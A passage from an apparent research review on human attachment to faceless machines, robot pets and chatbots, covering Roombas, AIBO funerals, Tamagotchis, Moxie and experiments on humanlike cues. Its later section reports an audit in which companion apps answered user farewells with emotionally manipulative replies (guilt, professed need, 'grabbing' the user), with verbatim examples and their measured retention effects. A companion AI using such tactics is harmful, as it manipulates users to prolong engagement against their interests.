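The enthusiasts were three times as likely to have named their Roomba and five times as likely to see a personality in it. The questions and formats differed, so the ratios are rough, but selection is the obvious explanation for most of the gap. Even the survey may overstate how fond people are of their Roombas, because it reached few, if any, of those who had stopped using theirs. Sung and colleagues say future research needs to include these people.

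The survey also bears on whether people must believe a machine has a mind to treat it socially. Of the 42 people who talked to their Roomba, only 18 said it had a personality. The other 24 greeted or praised it even though they reported seeing no personality in it, roughly as Nass and Reeves would expect if people apply social rules to machines out of habit. Owners who had named their Roomba were slightly more satisfied with it, rating it 4.99 on a seven-point scale against 4.57 for the rest. The researchers could not tell whether naming the machine made people happier with it or happier people were more likely to name it.

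Jodi Forlizzi's household studies avoid part of the selection problem. In the first, she and Carl DiSalvo gave people Roombas instead of looking for existing owners, and still saw them name the machine and give it personality traits, according to Sung and colleagues. In the second, Forlizzi compared the Roomba with a lightweight upright Hoover. A year later, households were still using the Roomba but had replaced the Hoover with another vacuum cleaner, according to the later survey. Neither machine has a face, so this comparison is about what a robot adds to a household appliance. It can't separate the effects of the Roomba's movement, its novelty and the work it saves, and people can keep using a machine without feeling anything for it. Ethnographies like these also often involve fewer than 20 people.

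### What could produce a bond without a face

Danger explains part of the soldiers' affection. Jed said he grew fond of a robot over time because it did work that could have killed or injured him. But people also grow attached to Roombas, which don't protect them from danger, so danger can't be a requirement for attachment.

Both machines are useful, and some Roomba owners felt that theirs had earned its name by helping so much. If people value objects mainly for being dependable, as Keefer's experiments suggest, they should like them less when they break down. The Marines who blew up their own robot fit that prediction, but the Roomba enthusiasts don't. They freed their Roombas from chair legs and cleaned the brushes and motors, and 27 of the 30 rearranged their homes to suit the machine. One woman kept buying replacements for early models that broke. The difference may be that a stuck vacuum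 cleaner wastes a few minutes, whereas a stuck bomb-disposal robot can mean that a person has to walk towards the bomb.

Usefulness alone does not explain this human language, however, because Carpenter found that her interviewees did not use it for their other everyday tools. Jed said a robot is unlike a hammer or a wrench because you can see it moving around, seemingly on its own.

The Roomba moves in a partly random pattern to cover the whole floor, and most of the enthusiasts took that randomness as a sign of personality. One man called one of his Roombas crazy and the other refined, although he knew they ran on the same or similar software. This fits the idea that people attribute intentions to things they can't easily predict. A bomb-disposal robot moves because its operator steers it, which may be why operators so often described it as part of themselves. People debating chatbots rarely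 discuss this kind of tie, but someone who drafts every message with a chatbot might come to feel something similar.

Both machines also need looking after. A soldier called Wade said that he took care of his robot as well as he did his team members, keeping it clean and charged and putting it away safely. His reason was partly selfish, since he would have to do the robot's job himself if it failed. Carpenter notes in the University of Washington Magazine article that the operator takes on something of a caregiving role, which includes cleaning sand out of the machine. Roomba owners did similar work and described it with words such as "rescue".

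Some Roomba owners felt sorry for the robot when it got trapped, even though it gave only an error signal. If De Freitas's caregiving explanation is right, an ordinary malfunction could prompt some care even after a company deleted lines such as "I get lonely when you're gone". The evidence for this is thin, because people who are already fond of a machine may be more willing to clean and rescue it, and neither Carpenter nor the Georgia Tech researchers can tell whether the fondness or the care came first.

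Naming a robot can also be a group joke. One of Carpenter's interviewees spent most of the week sleeping in a truck with two other men and the team's robot. The most junior man gave it a woman's name so that he would have someone to cuddle at night. After a bomb destroyed it, the team voted on a name for its replacement. Carpenter lists loneliness, boredom and humour among the reasons for this behaviour, and concludes that operators generally knew what they were doing when they treated a robot as a person or pet, and that their emotional investment was limited. A name alone is therefore poor evidence of attachment, since it may reflect real affection or just a shared joke.

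### Why these cases cannot show how much a face adds

People can grow fond of a machine that has no face or voice and cannot converse, and miss it when it is gone. A few clear cases are enough to establish this, so the small, self-selected samples barely weaken the finding. Sung and colleagues (2007) cautiously write that a humanlike or animal form "may not be required" for strong responses.

These studies can't show how much a face or voice adds to attachment, because none of them included a more humanlike machine for comparison. Suppose that 23 percent of owners name a plain Roomba, as in the survey, and that 60 percent would name an otherwise identical one with eyes and a voice. Removing the eyes and voice would then cut naming by more than half, even though thousands of people would still name the plain one. The 60 percent is invented, but nothing in the survey rules it out.

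Carpenter cites experiments that compared more and less humanlike robots. In one that she ran with Christoph Bartneck and Juliane Reichenbach, people praised highly humanlike robots more, and punished them less, than mechanical-looking ones. Groom and colleagues (2009) found that people were more likely to extend their sense of self into robots with a less humanlike form. Together, these findings suggest that appearance affects both the kind of tie people form and its strength. People might feel less affection for a plainer machine as a companion but identify with it more as a tool. But neither finding concerns bonds that had months to develop, so this is only a possibility.

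A machine without a face can still seem to have a mind. Eighteen of the 30 enthusiasts saw intentions, feelings or a unique character in their Roomba, so they may have bonded with it because it seemed alive. The Roomba studies are therefore compatible with the view that perceived mind drives attachment, and count only against the narrower idea that a product needs a face or speech to seem to have a mind. Owners also added humanlike cues themselves by choosing names and genders, and 43 of the 379 surveyed had bought their Roomba a costume. A user could likewise give the name Maya to the chatbot with the robot icon.

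These bonds also differ from the ones that worry regulators. The interviews offer reasonable evidence for only one of the four markers of attachment, distress at separation, and that distress was usually mild. No soldier described turning to a robot for comfort. The robots made operators safer by keeping them away from explosives, which is different from drawing confidence from a bond. Sung and colleagues studied what they call intimacy, a broad category that included recommending a Roomba to friends and moving the furniture for it.

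Two Roomba owners sounded dependent when they said they could never be without one, but they meant any Roomba, and a new one would presumably have satisfied them. The family that struggled to part with Spot came closer to needing a particular companion, yet they still sent it back. Nobody in either set of interviews described a machine crowding out friends or family, and for some households the Roomba was a regular topic of conversation. Neither research team set out to measure emotional dependence, so they could have missed some. A direct measure would probably have found little too, because a vacuum cleaner that can't answer offers little comfort to depend on.

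## Robot dog memorial services and virtual pets

Sony wanted people to grow fond of its robot dog AIBO, as Bandai did with the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized virtual pet, whereas nobody designed the Roomba or the bomb-disposal robot to win affection. AIBO wags its tail and a Tamagotchi beeps when it is hungry, so both have cues of life or need but few humanlike cues. Their owners' reactions are therefore relevant to what might happen if a company removed a chatbot's humanlike features but left it seeming alive or needy.

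### From discontinued product to memorial service

Sony began selling AIBO in June 1999 for 250,000 yen (then more than $2,000). The first 3,000 sold out in 20 minutes, according to Suzuki's *In Japan, robot dogs are for life* (2015), an AFP news report. The robot could walk, sit and kick a ball, and Sony programmed it to express six emotions. The last generation could also talk, so AIBO had some humanlike cues. Sony sold about 150,000 before ending production in 2006.

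Accounts differ on when repairs ended. In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, an ethnography of the memorial services, White and Katsuno (2021) write that Sony stopped servicing the robots when it stopped making them. Suzuki reports that Sony's "AIBO Clinic" stayed open until March 2014, and Satō adds in *Remembering AIBO* that spare parts had run out by then. The later date is probably right, since it also fits what happened to Hideko Mori, a 70-year-old owner in Tokyo. When her AIBO stopped moving in May 2014, after about eight years, she had to look for help outside Sony. She emailed a former employee on the dog's behalf, asking whether it had no choice but to die because it couldn't walk.

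The engineer sent her to A-FUN, a company that Nobuyuki Norimatsu, another former Sony employee, had founded to repair old Sony products. None of its staff had worked on AIBO, and their first repair took four months. Nobody made parts any more, so the staff took them from other AIBOs, which they bought at online auctions until owners began donating broken ones. The staff called these donated robots donors. Satō writes that the company hesitated to dismantle robots that people had treasured and wanted to pay its respects first. Bungen Oi, head priest of the Kofukuji temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, agreed to hold a service. The first was in January 2015, for 17 robots by Satō's count and 19 by Suzuki's.

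White attended the sixth service, in April 2018. The robots stood on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen, before a crowd of about fifty. Oi chanted from the Lotus Sutra, then walked along the row waving prayer beads to free the robots' spirits from their mechanical bodies. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra with two robot dogs. Afterwards A-FUN's staff packed the AIBOs into boxes and sent them away to be used for parts.

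White and Katsuno count 109 robots at this service, while Suzuki (2018), in *Fido funeral*, counts 114 at a service on 26 April. These are almost certainly the same service, and neither account explains the difference. The temple received robots from owners as well as from A-FUN, so one count may have omitted some of them.

Attendance at the services matters more than the exact number of robots, because a photograph of a hundred robot dogs on an altar doesn't show that a hundred owners came to mourn. White and Katsuno say that A-FUN's employees outnumbered the owners. Burch (2018), in *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs*, adds that the services were closed to the public and that staff stood in for the robots' families. The letters that owners sent with their robots are better evidence of grief. One owner asked A-FUN to help other AIBOs and wrote, "Tears rose in my eyes when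 I decided to say goodbye." Another was relieved that someone would say a prayer.

These owners were a small and self-selected group. By April 2018, A-FUN had held memorial services for about 800 AIBOs, roughly 0.5% of those sold. Other owners may have grieved privately, stored a broken robot or thrown it out without regret.

### Animism, spare parts and amusement

Popular accounts often explain the services partly through Japanese culture. In *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*, Hsu (2015) attributes owners' openness in part to Japanese attitudes towards robots, but also to tendencies that people share everywhere. Cultural explanations usually cite animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural objects such as rivers and trees, and the Buddhist teaching that all things have the Buddha-nature. Oi told Suzuki that "all things have a bit of soul". Japanese people also hold memorials for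 dolls, and have held them for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603.

But memorial services for needles weaken the case for treating such a service as evidence of grief, since someone can thank a needle without missing it. Japanese animism also can't explain why people elsewhere mourn machines. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, cite research on people who mourned the home robots Jibo and Kuri and the Mars rover Opportunity on social media, while fully acknowledging that the machines were artificial. White and Katsuno agree with scholars who criticize attributing animism to a uniform Japanese culture, and they regard sensing life in a machine as an ability that people learn and that robot companies have reason to encourage.

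The services also have a practical explanation. A-FUN needed parts, and a ceremony made it easier for owners to give up their robots and for technicians to cut them open. Norimatsu told Suzuki that the company takes no parts before the funeral, and that the rite returns the souls to the owners and leaves a machine his staff can use. This explains the timing of the services and why a repair company organised them. It also assumes some attachment, because neither owners nor technicians would need a ceremony to dismantle something nobody cared about. Norimatsu says the services have contributed to his company's success, although he and Oi both deny that money is the motive.

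White and Katsuno emphasise amusement. Sony's engineers wanted AIBO to have *seimeikan*, a "sense of life", which they thought required surprise and charm as well as realistic movement. They rewrote two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics so that AIBO would love its owners but sometimes say "nasty things" back to them. They also gave it four stages of development, from infancy to adulthood. Owners added a fifth, death, which the engineers had considered programming but rejected as a bad idea for an entertainment robot. Norimatsu similarly thinks people love AIBO because, like a child, it is disobedient at first and changes over the years.

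On this account, people enjoy treating AIBO as alive without settling whether it is. Oi told Satō that AIBO is a machine without feelings that acts as a mirror for human emotions, but the prayer he wrote for the service addresses "the spirit seemingly within the machine". A technology consultant named Matsunaga told White and Katsuno that he thinks his belongings have spirit because he wants to think so. Both cases complicate the view that attachment depends on perceived mind, because neither man holds a factual belief that a disclaimer could correct.

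The ethnography offers much stronger evidence about the people who build, promote and bless companion robots than about the owners of the broken ones. Its main informant is a priest who enjoys jokes and quantum physics, and White and Katsuno call the service an "admittedly marginal scene". Owners may also be more playful at a public ritual than when alone with a broken robot, and their letters are sadder in tone than the ethnography. Amusement may explain how the organisers could hold a mostly serious funeral for machines, but it is a less convincing explanation of why people cried.

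### Virtual pets that need feeding

A Tamagotchi has far fewer features than AIBO. Bandai released it in 1996 as a plastic egg with a small screen and three buttons. A creature hatches on the screen and signals when it wants something, and the owner presses the buttons to feed it, play with it, discipline it or clean up its droppings. It grows up if the owner cares for it well and dies if neglected. *Purr-ogrammed love* (Dodd, Fowler and Lottridge, 2025), a narrative review of 45 academic texts on virtual pets, contrasts this with a game such as Candy Crush, which pauses until the player returns. The review defines a virtual pet partly by its reliance on the user, so the need for care is central to the product.

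Bandai has softened how it depicts its virtual pets' deaths. Early versions showed a gravestone and a ghost, while later ones show the creature with a halo or returning to space.

Twelve of the 45 texts discuss birth or death, and they disagree about what a virtual death means to the owner. One theorist argues that it trivialises death, because the owner can neglect a creature until it dies without any moral repercussions. Others describe real anguish, and fans built memorial websites for their pets. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek observed that some children overfed another child's Tamagotchi until it died, knowing that this would hurt the owner. If so, even these children recognised the owner's attachment. Much of this literature consists of argument and personal accounts, and some of it is hard to take at face value, such as the claim, which Dodd and colleagues repeat from two theoretical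 works, that the toy directly caused nervous breakdowns and death.

The evidence on guilt is even weaker. One theorist interprets the Tamagotchi as teaching girls that mothers are entirely responsible for how their children turn out and will eventually fail. This interpretation of the design doesn't establish that girls felt guilty when the creature died.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who studied children with Tamagotchis and other electronic toys, argued in her 2011 book *Alone Together* that people come to love what they nurture. She describes an eight-year-old girl who had "buried" three dead Tamagotchis in a dresser drawer, refused to restart them, and persuaded her mother to buy replacements. This is a single anecdote, and children also enjoy funerals as games. But her refusal is more interesting than the burial, because a restarted Tamagotchi would have worked as well as a new one.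 She seems to have thought of each dead Tamagotchi as an individual that a restart could not bring back.

*The Effects of Interacting with a Computer-Simulated Virtual Pet Dog* (Tsai, 2008) provides more systematic evidence from a classroom study. In the study, 51 pupils in grades 4 and 5 in Surrey, British Columbia, spent three weeks playing Nintendogs, a Nintendo game in which players look after a puppy. The pupils took tests of empathy and of attitudes to the humane treatment of animals three weeks before they got the game, just before they got it, and after they had finished. They also kept weekly logs and answered interview questions.

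In the interviews, most pupils described an emotional bond with the virtual dog and believed that it had emotions, needs and interests. Scores for empathy and humane attitudes rose after the three weeks of play. Pupils who reported a closer bond tended to have higher empathy scores, but more empathetic children may bond more readily. The initial three weeks without the game make it somewhat less likely that ordinary change was mistaken for an effect. Tsai still calls for an independent control group, because pupils who knew what the study was about might have given kinder answers after caring for a virtual puppy. Because most pupils believed the dog had emotions, the study can't separate the effect of caring for it from the effect of believing it had a mind.

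Other studies in Dodd and colleagues' review suggest that caring for a virtual pet matters less to children than the pet's design implies. In one preschool, children told their teachers that they enjoyed the caregiving and the responsibility, but they spent their time on the mini-games. In another study, researchers asked children aged four to six whether phrases such as "always wants to play" described a stuffed toy pug, a Nintendogs pug or both. The children tended to choose the stuffed toy, especially for phrases about love. A stuffed toy never gets hungry and can't die of neglect, so a toy must be able to win a child's affection without signalling need. Softness and dependability may work as well or better, which is closer to what Keefer's work on objects would predict.

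Bonds with virtual pets can also end abruptly. Dodd and colleagues point out that people mourn a virtual pet only if it dies while they still find it interesting. Once they are bored, they may not notice its death. The attachment can be real while it lasts, but a few intense weeks in a playground craze do not establish long-term dependence. The review contains little about dependence. The most relevant study it covers put a virtual pet on tablets in older people's homes. Participants generally enjoyed it, but one concern was that they might turn to the pet when lonely instead of seeking other people.

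### A cushion with a tail

Qoobo, a robot from the Tokyo company Yukai Engineering, has far fewer animal features than AIBO. It is a furry cushion with no head, face or legs, only a tail that moves when someone strokes the cushion. A smaller version, Petit Qoobo, also responds to sounds and has a faint heartbeat. Red Dot's *Petit Qoobo*, a design-award entry, explains that the designers left out every animal feature except the tail so that users could imagine the creature's appearance and personality. According to the three-factor theory, people who want company fill in missing features in this way.

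Some users clearly like Qoobo. *Qoobo cured my pandemic blues*, published in Digital Trends, describes how it affected one reviewer's life during the pandemic, though a single enthusiastic review proves little. Yukai Engineering, the manufacturer, announced in 2019 that its own study found people felt less stressed when using Qoobo than when not using it. But a cushion can relax people without their becoming attached to it.

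In an independent study by Voysey, Baillie and colleagues (2025), *Co-designing Zoomorphic Robot Concepts for Animal Welfare Education*, 11 animal-welfare educators and 24 children aged 8 to 11 tried Qoobo and another animal-like robot in separate workshops. Both groups found Qoobo's fur, heartbeat and tail animal-like, but thought the lack of a face made it less like a pet. They wanted a robot that could teach children to read an animal's mood, and a face is unusually useful for that.

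University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes an experiment that added faces and sounds to Qoobo. The 24 volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that overlaid five kinds of face and five kinds of sound on the cushion. They ranked the combinations by how clearly each expressed emotion and how much empathy they felt for the robot. Faces were consistently better than sounds at creating a connection. Removing a face may therefore make a robot less appealing, even if the face isn't human. But the news release reports no comparison with the bare cushion, so the size of any such effect is unclear. The rankings also covered empathy during a headset session, which is not the same as attachment.

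The same volunteers found emotions easier to recognize in human sounds than in animal sounds, but they liked the human sounds less. If this result holds beyond this robot, replacing a product's human voice with a purr might make it more lovable, even though the change removes a humanlike cue.

### What happened when Moxie shut down

Moxie, by contrast, had almost every cue that Qoobo lacks. The American company Embodied sold it to help children develop social and emotional skills. It was about a foot tall, with a soft blue body, large green eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight, and it used a large language model to hold open-ended conversations. Embodied ran out of money in December 2024. In its *Closing FAQs*, the company told parents that the service would probably end within days, that nothing would work offline, and that it could not offer refunds. The FAQs included a letter to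 help parents explain the closure to their children.

Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* reported at the time on videos of crying children saying goodbye to the robot. *Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) analysed the company's messages and users' online reactions, and concluded that the lack of a planned ending left parents with the emotional and technical burden.

The videos are moving, but they can't show how common such grief was. When Yang and colleagues searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in August 2025, they found only 11 different videos directly about the shutdown, although Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families. Parents are also more likely to film and post a child crying than one who seems indifferent. The team then showed four clips of distressed children to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible. The study is evidence of what adults thought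 about the shutdown, and participants didn't need to have owned a Moxie.

Those adults split almost evenly over whether the service should have continued. Some thought keeping the robot running would prolong an unhealthy dependence. One was appalled that the developers had programmed the robot "to more or less simulate death". A goodbye scene that makes a server failure look like a friend dying may itself cause some of the distress, apart from the loss of service.

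The evidence doesn't permit ranking these products by the grief they caused, or concluding that Moxie caused more because it seemed more human. Moxie's users lost it all at once, while AIBO's owners had years to find a repairer. Yang and colleagues argue that physical robots create deeper bonds than chatbots, but Dodd and colleagues report no evidence that AIBO gave more emotional comfort than a virtual dog on a screen.

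Childhood attachments to robots don't always fade quickly, either. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study of 19 families with educational reading robots. Eighteen of the families kept the robot after the children had outgrown it. They continued to charge it, displayed it in meaningful places and gave it a role in new household routines. Keeping a robot on a shelf is weak evidence of attachment by the four markers, but it counts against the idea that children always get bored and forget.

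### Removing the human and keeping the needy

These cases suggest distinguishing humanlike cues from cues of life or need, which designers can overlook if they are only told to make a product "less humanlike". A cue of life or need suggests that the product is alive, and may also suggest that it will suffer if its owner neglects it. The table applies this distinction to chatbots. Its last column is an extrapolation, since none of these toys and robots was a text chatbot.

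| Type of cue | In toys and robots | Possible equivalent in a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Moxie's boyish voice | A human name, a portrait, "I feel" |
| Life | Qoobo's tail and heartbeat, AIBO's disobedience | Moods, growth, unprompted messages |
| Need | A hungry Tamagotchi | An icon that droops when the user stays away |

Suppose a company replaces Maya's portrait with a small green blob. The blob has no name and never says "I", but it glows when the user writes, fades after a day of silence and curls up if nobody opens the app for a week. The company would have built something like a Tamagotchi around a fluent language model. This design might engage the caregiving system more than the old one did, and a user who felt free to ignore Maya might hesitate to let the blob fade. An audit that counted human names, faces and first-person pronouns would still find a large improvement.

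No one knows how much more it would engage people. Tsai didn't give pupils a version of the virtual dog that looked the same but needed nothing, and the Glasgow researchers varied faces and sounds but not need. Judging by the stuffed pug, removing need might not reduce affection much. People might also take longer to get bored with a chatbot than with a Tamagotchi, because a Tamagotchi soon runs out of new things to do and a language model doesn't.

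*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes a design that would make a good test. The companion would be cloud-shaped, with few humanlike features and a life cycle that the user knows about from the start. It would help the user practise relationship skills through role-play clearly marked as fiction, and then come to its planned end. The design is meant to limit over-attachment and prevent the ambiguous loss that people can feel when a companion changes or vanishes without a clear ending.

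The first expectation is plausible, since Moxie's families had only days to prepare. The second is more doubtful, because a Tamagotchi also had few humanlike features and a limited life, and some children still grieved for it. The cloud might not cause such grief if it never appears to need the user, because its end would then not look like the result of neglect. But a known lifespan may also make the cloud seem more alive, and users could become more protective of it as the end approaches.

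## Short experiments that change a chatbot's cues or deny it a mind

A text chatbot's humanlike cues are much easier to change than a robot's. Researchers can edit the chatbot's instructions to change its name, tone and apparent warmth, then randomly assign people to the different versions. They can also keep the chatbot the same and change only what people are told about it beforehand. Both kinds of experiment are closer to the choice between Maya and the robot icon than studies with vacuum cleaners are, but most last less than half an hour.

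### More and less humanlike versions of one chatbot

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers first measured how humanlike people find an ordinary chatbot. In 2024, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, about everyday matters such as food. The researchers told everyone that it was a chatbot and barred it from claiming a body, emotions or other human traits. About 68% still rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and only 25% found it machinelike. On similar scales, 78% called it empathetic and 75% conscious.

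The figure for consciousness is hard to take literally. When the researchers asked people to explain in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Most often, they mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood the user's perspective (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). People may agree that a chatbot is "conscious" when a questionnaire uses the word, even if they wouldn't have brought it up themselves.

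These percentages are rough. Comments about speed went into one category whether the person found the pace natural or suspiciously quick. A language model sorted the answers, using categories on which two human coders had often disagreed (their average agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the gap between conversation flow and consciousness is so wide that coding errors are unlikely to explain it.

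Designers can easily add or remove a delay before each reply, but flow and perspective-taking are cues that come with a chatbot's usefulness. A model that was worse at working out what the user meant would also be worse at practical tasks, such as helping with tax forms.

In the second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to one of four versions of GPT-4o. They varied two bundles of cues independently. The presentation cues were either a human emoji, a first name such as Alex, casual language and replies that varied in length and delay, or a robot emoji and fast, uniform, neutral replies. The social cues made the chatbot either warm, empathetic and curious about the user or factual and focused on the task.

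People rated the version with both bundles of humanlike cues 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. Each bundle alone added about 0.2 points. The cues made no significant difference to how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed. The difference in humanlikeness was modest even though the two versions differed in name, picture, tone, pace and warmth, presumably because both were equally fluent. This suggests that removing all these cues would lower the average rating by less than half a point.

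People did write more to the humanlike version, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. They may have enjoyed the conversation more. But the humanlike chatbot also wrote longer messages, without being instructed to, and people may simply have replied at greater length.

Trust did not change. Each participant received 100 points, convertible into money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot then decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. This null result is much more convincing than most in this literature, but it only covers trust with money, which can be low even when people are very fond of someone.

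Some countries differed from the average. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to think it would make a good friend, and they reported trusting it more. In Japan, all three measures fell when the chatbot had the humanlike presentation without the warmth. This fits poorly with the idea, common in accounts of the AIBO memorial services, that Japanese culture makes people especially open to humanlike machines. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity. Another possible explanation is that casual language from a stranger seems ruder in Japanese than in Portuguese.

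Neither explanation may be needed, because the country differences could be due to chance. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to reliably detect fairly large effects but not small ones, and the researchers compared many outcomes. They call the country results exploratory. Someone should repeat the comparison before a company designs one chatbot for Brazil and another for Japan.

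Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that humanlike design is not inherently risky. Three of the four researchers work at Google, and the fourth was affiliated with the company during the research. Their conclusion is reasonable for trust in short, everyday conversations, and they acknowledge that people seeking emotional support in a crisis might respond differently. The closest they came to measuring attachment was asking whether the chatbot would make a good friend.

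### What people remove to make a chatbot less human

In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 Americans to rewrite chatbot replies to sound less human. Two people assessed each of 700 replies, and at least one saw something humanlike in about 80% of them. From the participants' edits and earlier research, Cheng and colleagues compiled 28 types of change, 13 of which appeared only in the edits. The table gives some of their examples.

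| Before | After | Type of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "My favorite movie is" | "An iconic movie is" | Remove a personal opinion |
| "How does this make you feel?" | Deleted | Remove interest in the user's views |
| "I voted for" | "AI systems cannot vote" | State a limitation |
| "I don't remember" | "I have insufficient data" | Refer to how the system works |
| "Alright, I'm ready!" | "I'm prepared for input." | Sound more mechanical |
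| "We can help" | "People can help" | Stop counting the system among humans |

The last two rows show different kinds of edit. Replacing "we" with "people" corrects a false suggestion, whereas "I'm prepared for input" only makes the chatbot sound like a robot from an old film, and it still says "I". Another participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI" in those years, which removed the claim to be human but still gave the chatbot a childhood.

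Humanlike cues are also hard to separate. Cheng and colleagues point out that the two words "I'm sorry" suggest an emotion, empathy for the user and a sense of self. Removing the cues from a reply such as "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" might take three changes and leave nothing. Some participants thought that responding to the user at all was humanlike, but kept the response because a chatbot that doesn't respond is useless.

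People also disagreed about which changes made a reply less human. Some deleted "maybe" because doubt seemed human, while others added hedges because firm opinions seemed human. Some removed scripted customer-service politeness, and others made rude replies more polite. If a regulator told companies to make their chatbots "less humanlike", two companies trying to comply could therefore make opposite changes.

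Participants also treated mistakes as humanlike and corrected typos, bad grammar and faulty arithmetic. If Keefer's object account applies to chatbots, these corrections could increase attachment, because a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is more dependable. This is speculation, since Cheng and colleagues did not measure how any of the rewrites affected users. They found 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's replies, but only five tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism.

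### A companion compared with a task assistant

Empathy is more likely than opinions about films and votes to bring someone back to a chatbot after a bad day. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of empathy by comparing an empathetic companion with an AI assistant that expressed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot that could perform only a few tasks.

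The companion relieved loneliness more than the assistant did. The researchers attribute this mainly to people feeling heard, meaning they felt the chatbot understood them and received their words with attention, empathy and respect. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the researchers assigned people to different chatbots but could only measure who felt heard. Someone who felt better for another reason might have given the chatbot credit for listening.

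This is the best evidence from short experiments that removing a humanlike cue weakens something close to attachment, since the assistant without empathy was a poorer safe haven. But the relief the companion gave was temporary. In another of the team's experiments, people talked to a companion every day for a week, and De Freitas notes in his later review that the benefit returned with each session but did not build up.

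The comparison may also understate how much comfort an assistant can give. Unlike the unempathetic version in the experiment, the current general-purpose assistants that people use for company will express sympathy when someone describes a divorce.

### What happens when people say goodbye

A companion can also express need, which De Freitas believes engages people's caregiving system. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied this at the moment a user tries to leave.

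The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In conversations with Cleverbot, 23% included a farewell. The figure was about 12% for Flourish, a wellness companion, and also for the team's own week-long loneliness experiment. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye, and in the longest conversations more than half did. Users can end a chat by just closing the window, so saying goodbye is a good example of a social habit that people carry over to machines.

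The researchers then audited how companion apps respond to farewells, collecting 200 replies from each of six apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the authors judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. No human users were involved, so only the apps' replies were genuine, although the abstract describes the 1,200 farewells as "real".

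Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, had none, so companion apps evidently don't have to use them. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 13% described physically holding the user back or refusing permission to go.

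De Freitas and colleagues link the difference between Flourish and the other five apps to what each company designed its product to do. They may be right, since the other five earn more when people stay longer. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a possessive fictional boyfriend might grab the user's wrist because someone wrote him that way. The audit shows that these replies are common, but not that a company planned them.

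To measure the effect of such replies, the team ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye message. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. They did not know they would earn a bonus for staying.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
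| --- | --- | --- |
| "Goodbye and take care" | 16 | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.46 |
| "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, makes the effect sound more alarming than the results in the table, because people who received the plain goodbye sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply kept people a little over 80 seconds longer.

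These results fit poorly with the caregiving explanation. The appeal to need had the smallest effect of the five replies, adding about 26 seconds, and neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people in any group stayed. Curiosity explained the effect of the most successful reply, while anger explained some of the extra messages after all five. People seem to have stayed partly to find out what Jessie would say and partly to tell her off.

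De Freitas, who cites this research in support of his caregiving account, could reasonably answer that people don't feel responsible for a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. He predicts that a chatbot's expressions of need will influence users more if they are already attached, and the experiment included no users with an established bond. The result therefore leaves his theory with little support but does not refute it.

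The messages people sent after Jessie's reply fit the idea of social habits better. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. Even after the appeal to need, 54% were polite. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but another reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

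If these results hold for real products, rules against chatbots expressing need would remove one of the less effective ways of keeping people in a conversation. The most effective way, arousing curiosity, hardly requires a humanlike chatbot. A version with a robot icon could end with "One more result is available" and would probably arouse some of the same curiosity. A ban on needy replies may still be worthwhile, because people can find them distressing or insulting even when they don't stay. In the team's final experiment, needy and coercive replies did the most to make people consider quitting the app and speak badly of it, which gives companies a commercial reason to drop them.

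### A name and a story for a toy insect

A company can also add humanlike cues by changing what it tells people about a product, without changing the product itself. Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal tested this with a much simpler machine in *Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction* (2015). They asked people to strike a Hexbug Nano, a toy insect a few centimetres long that moves by vibrating, and measured how long they hesitated. For some participants, the researchers first introduced the toy with a name and a short story about it.

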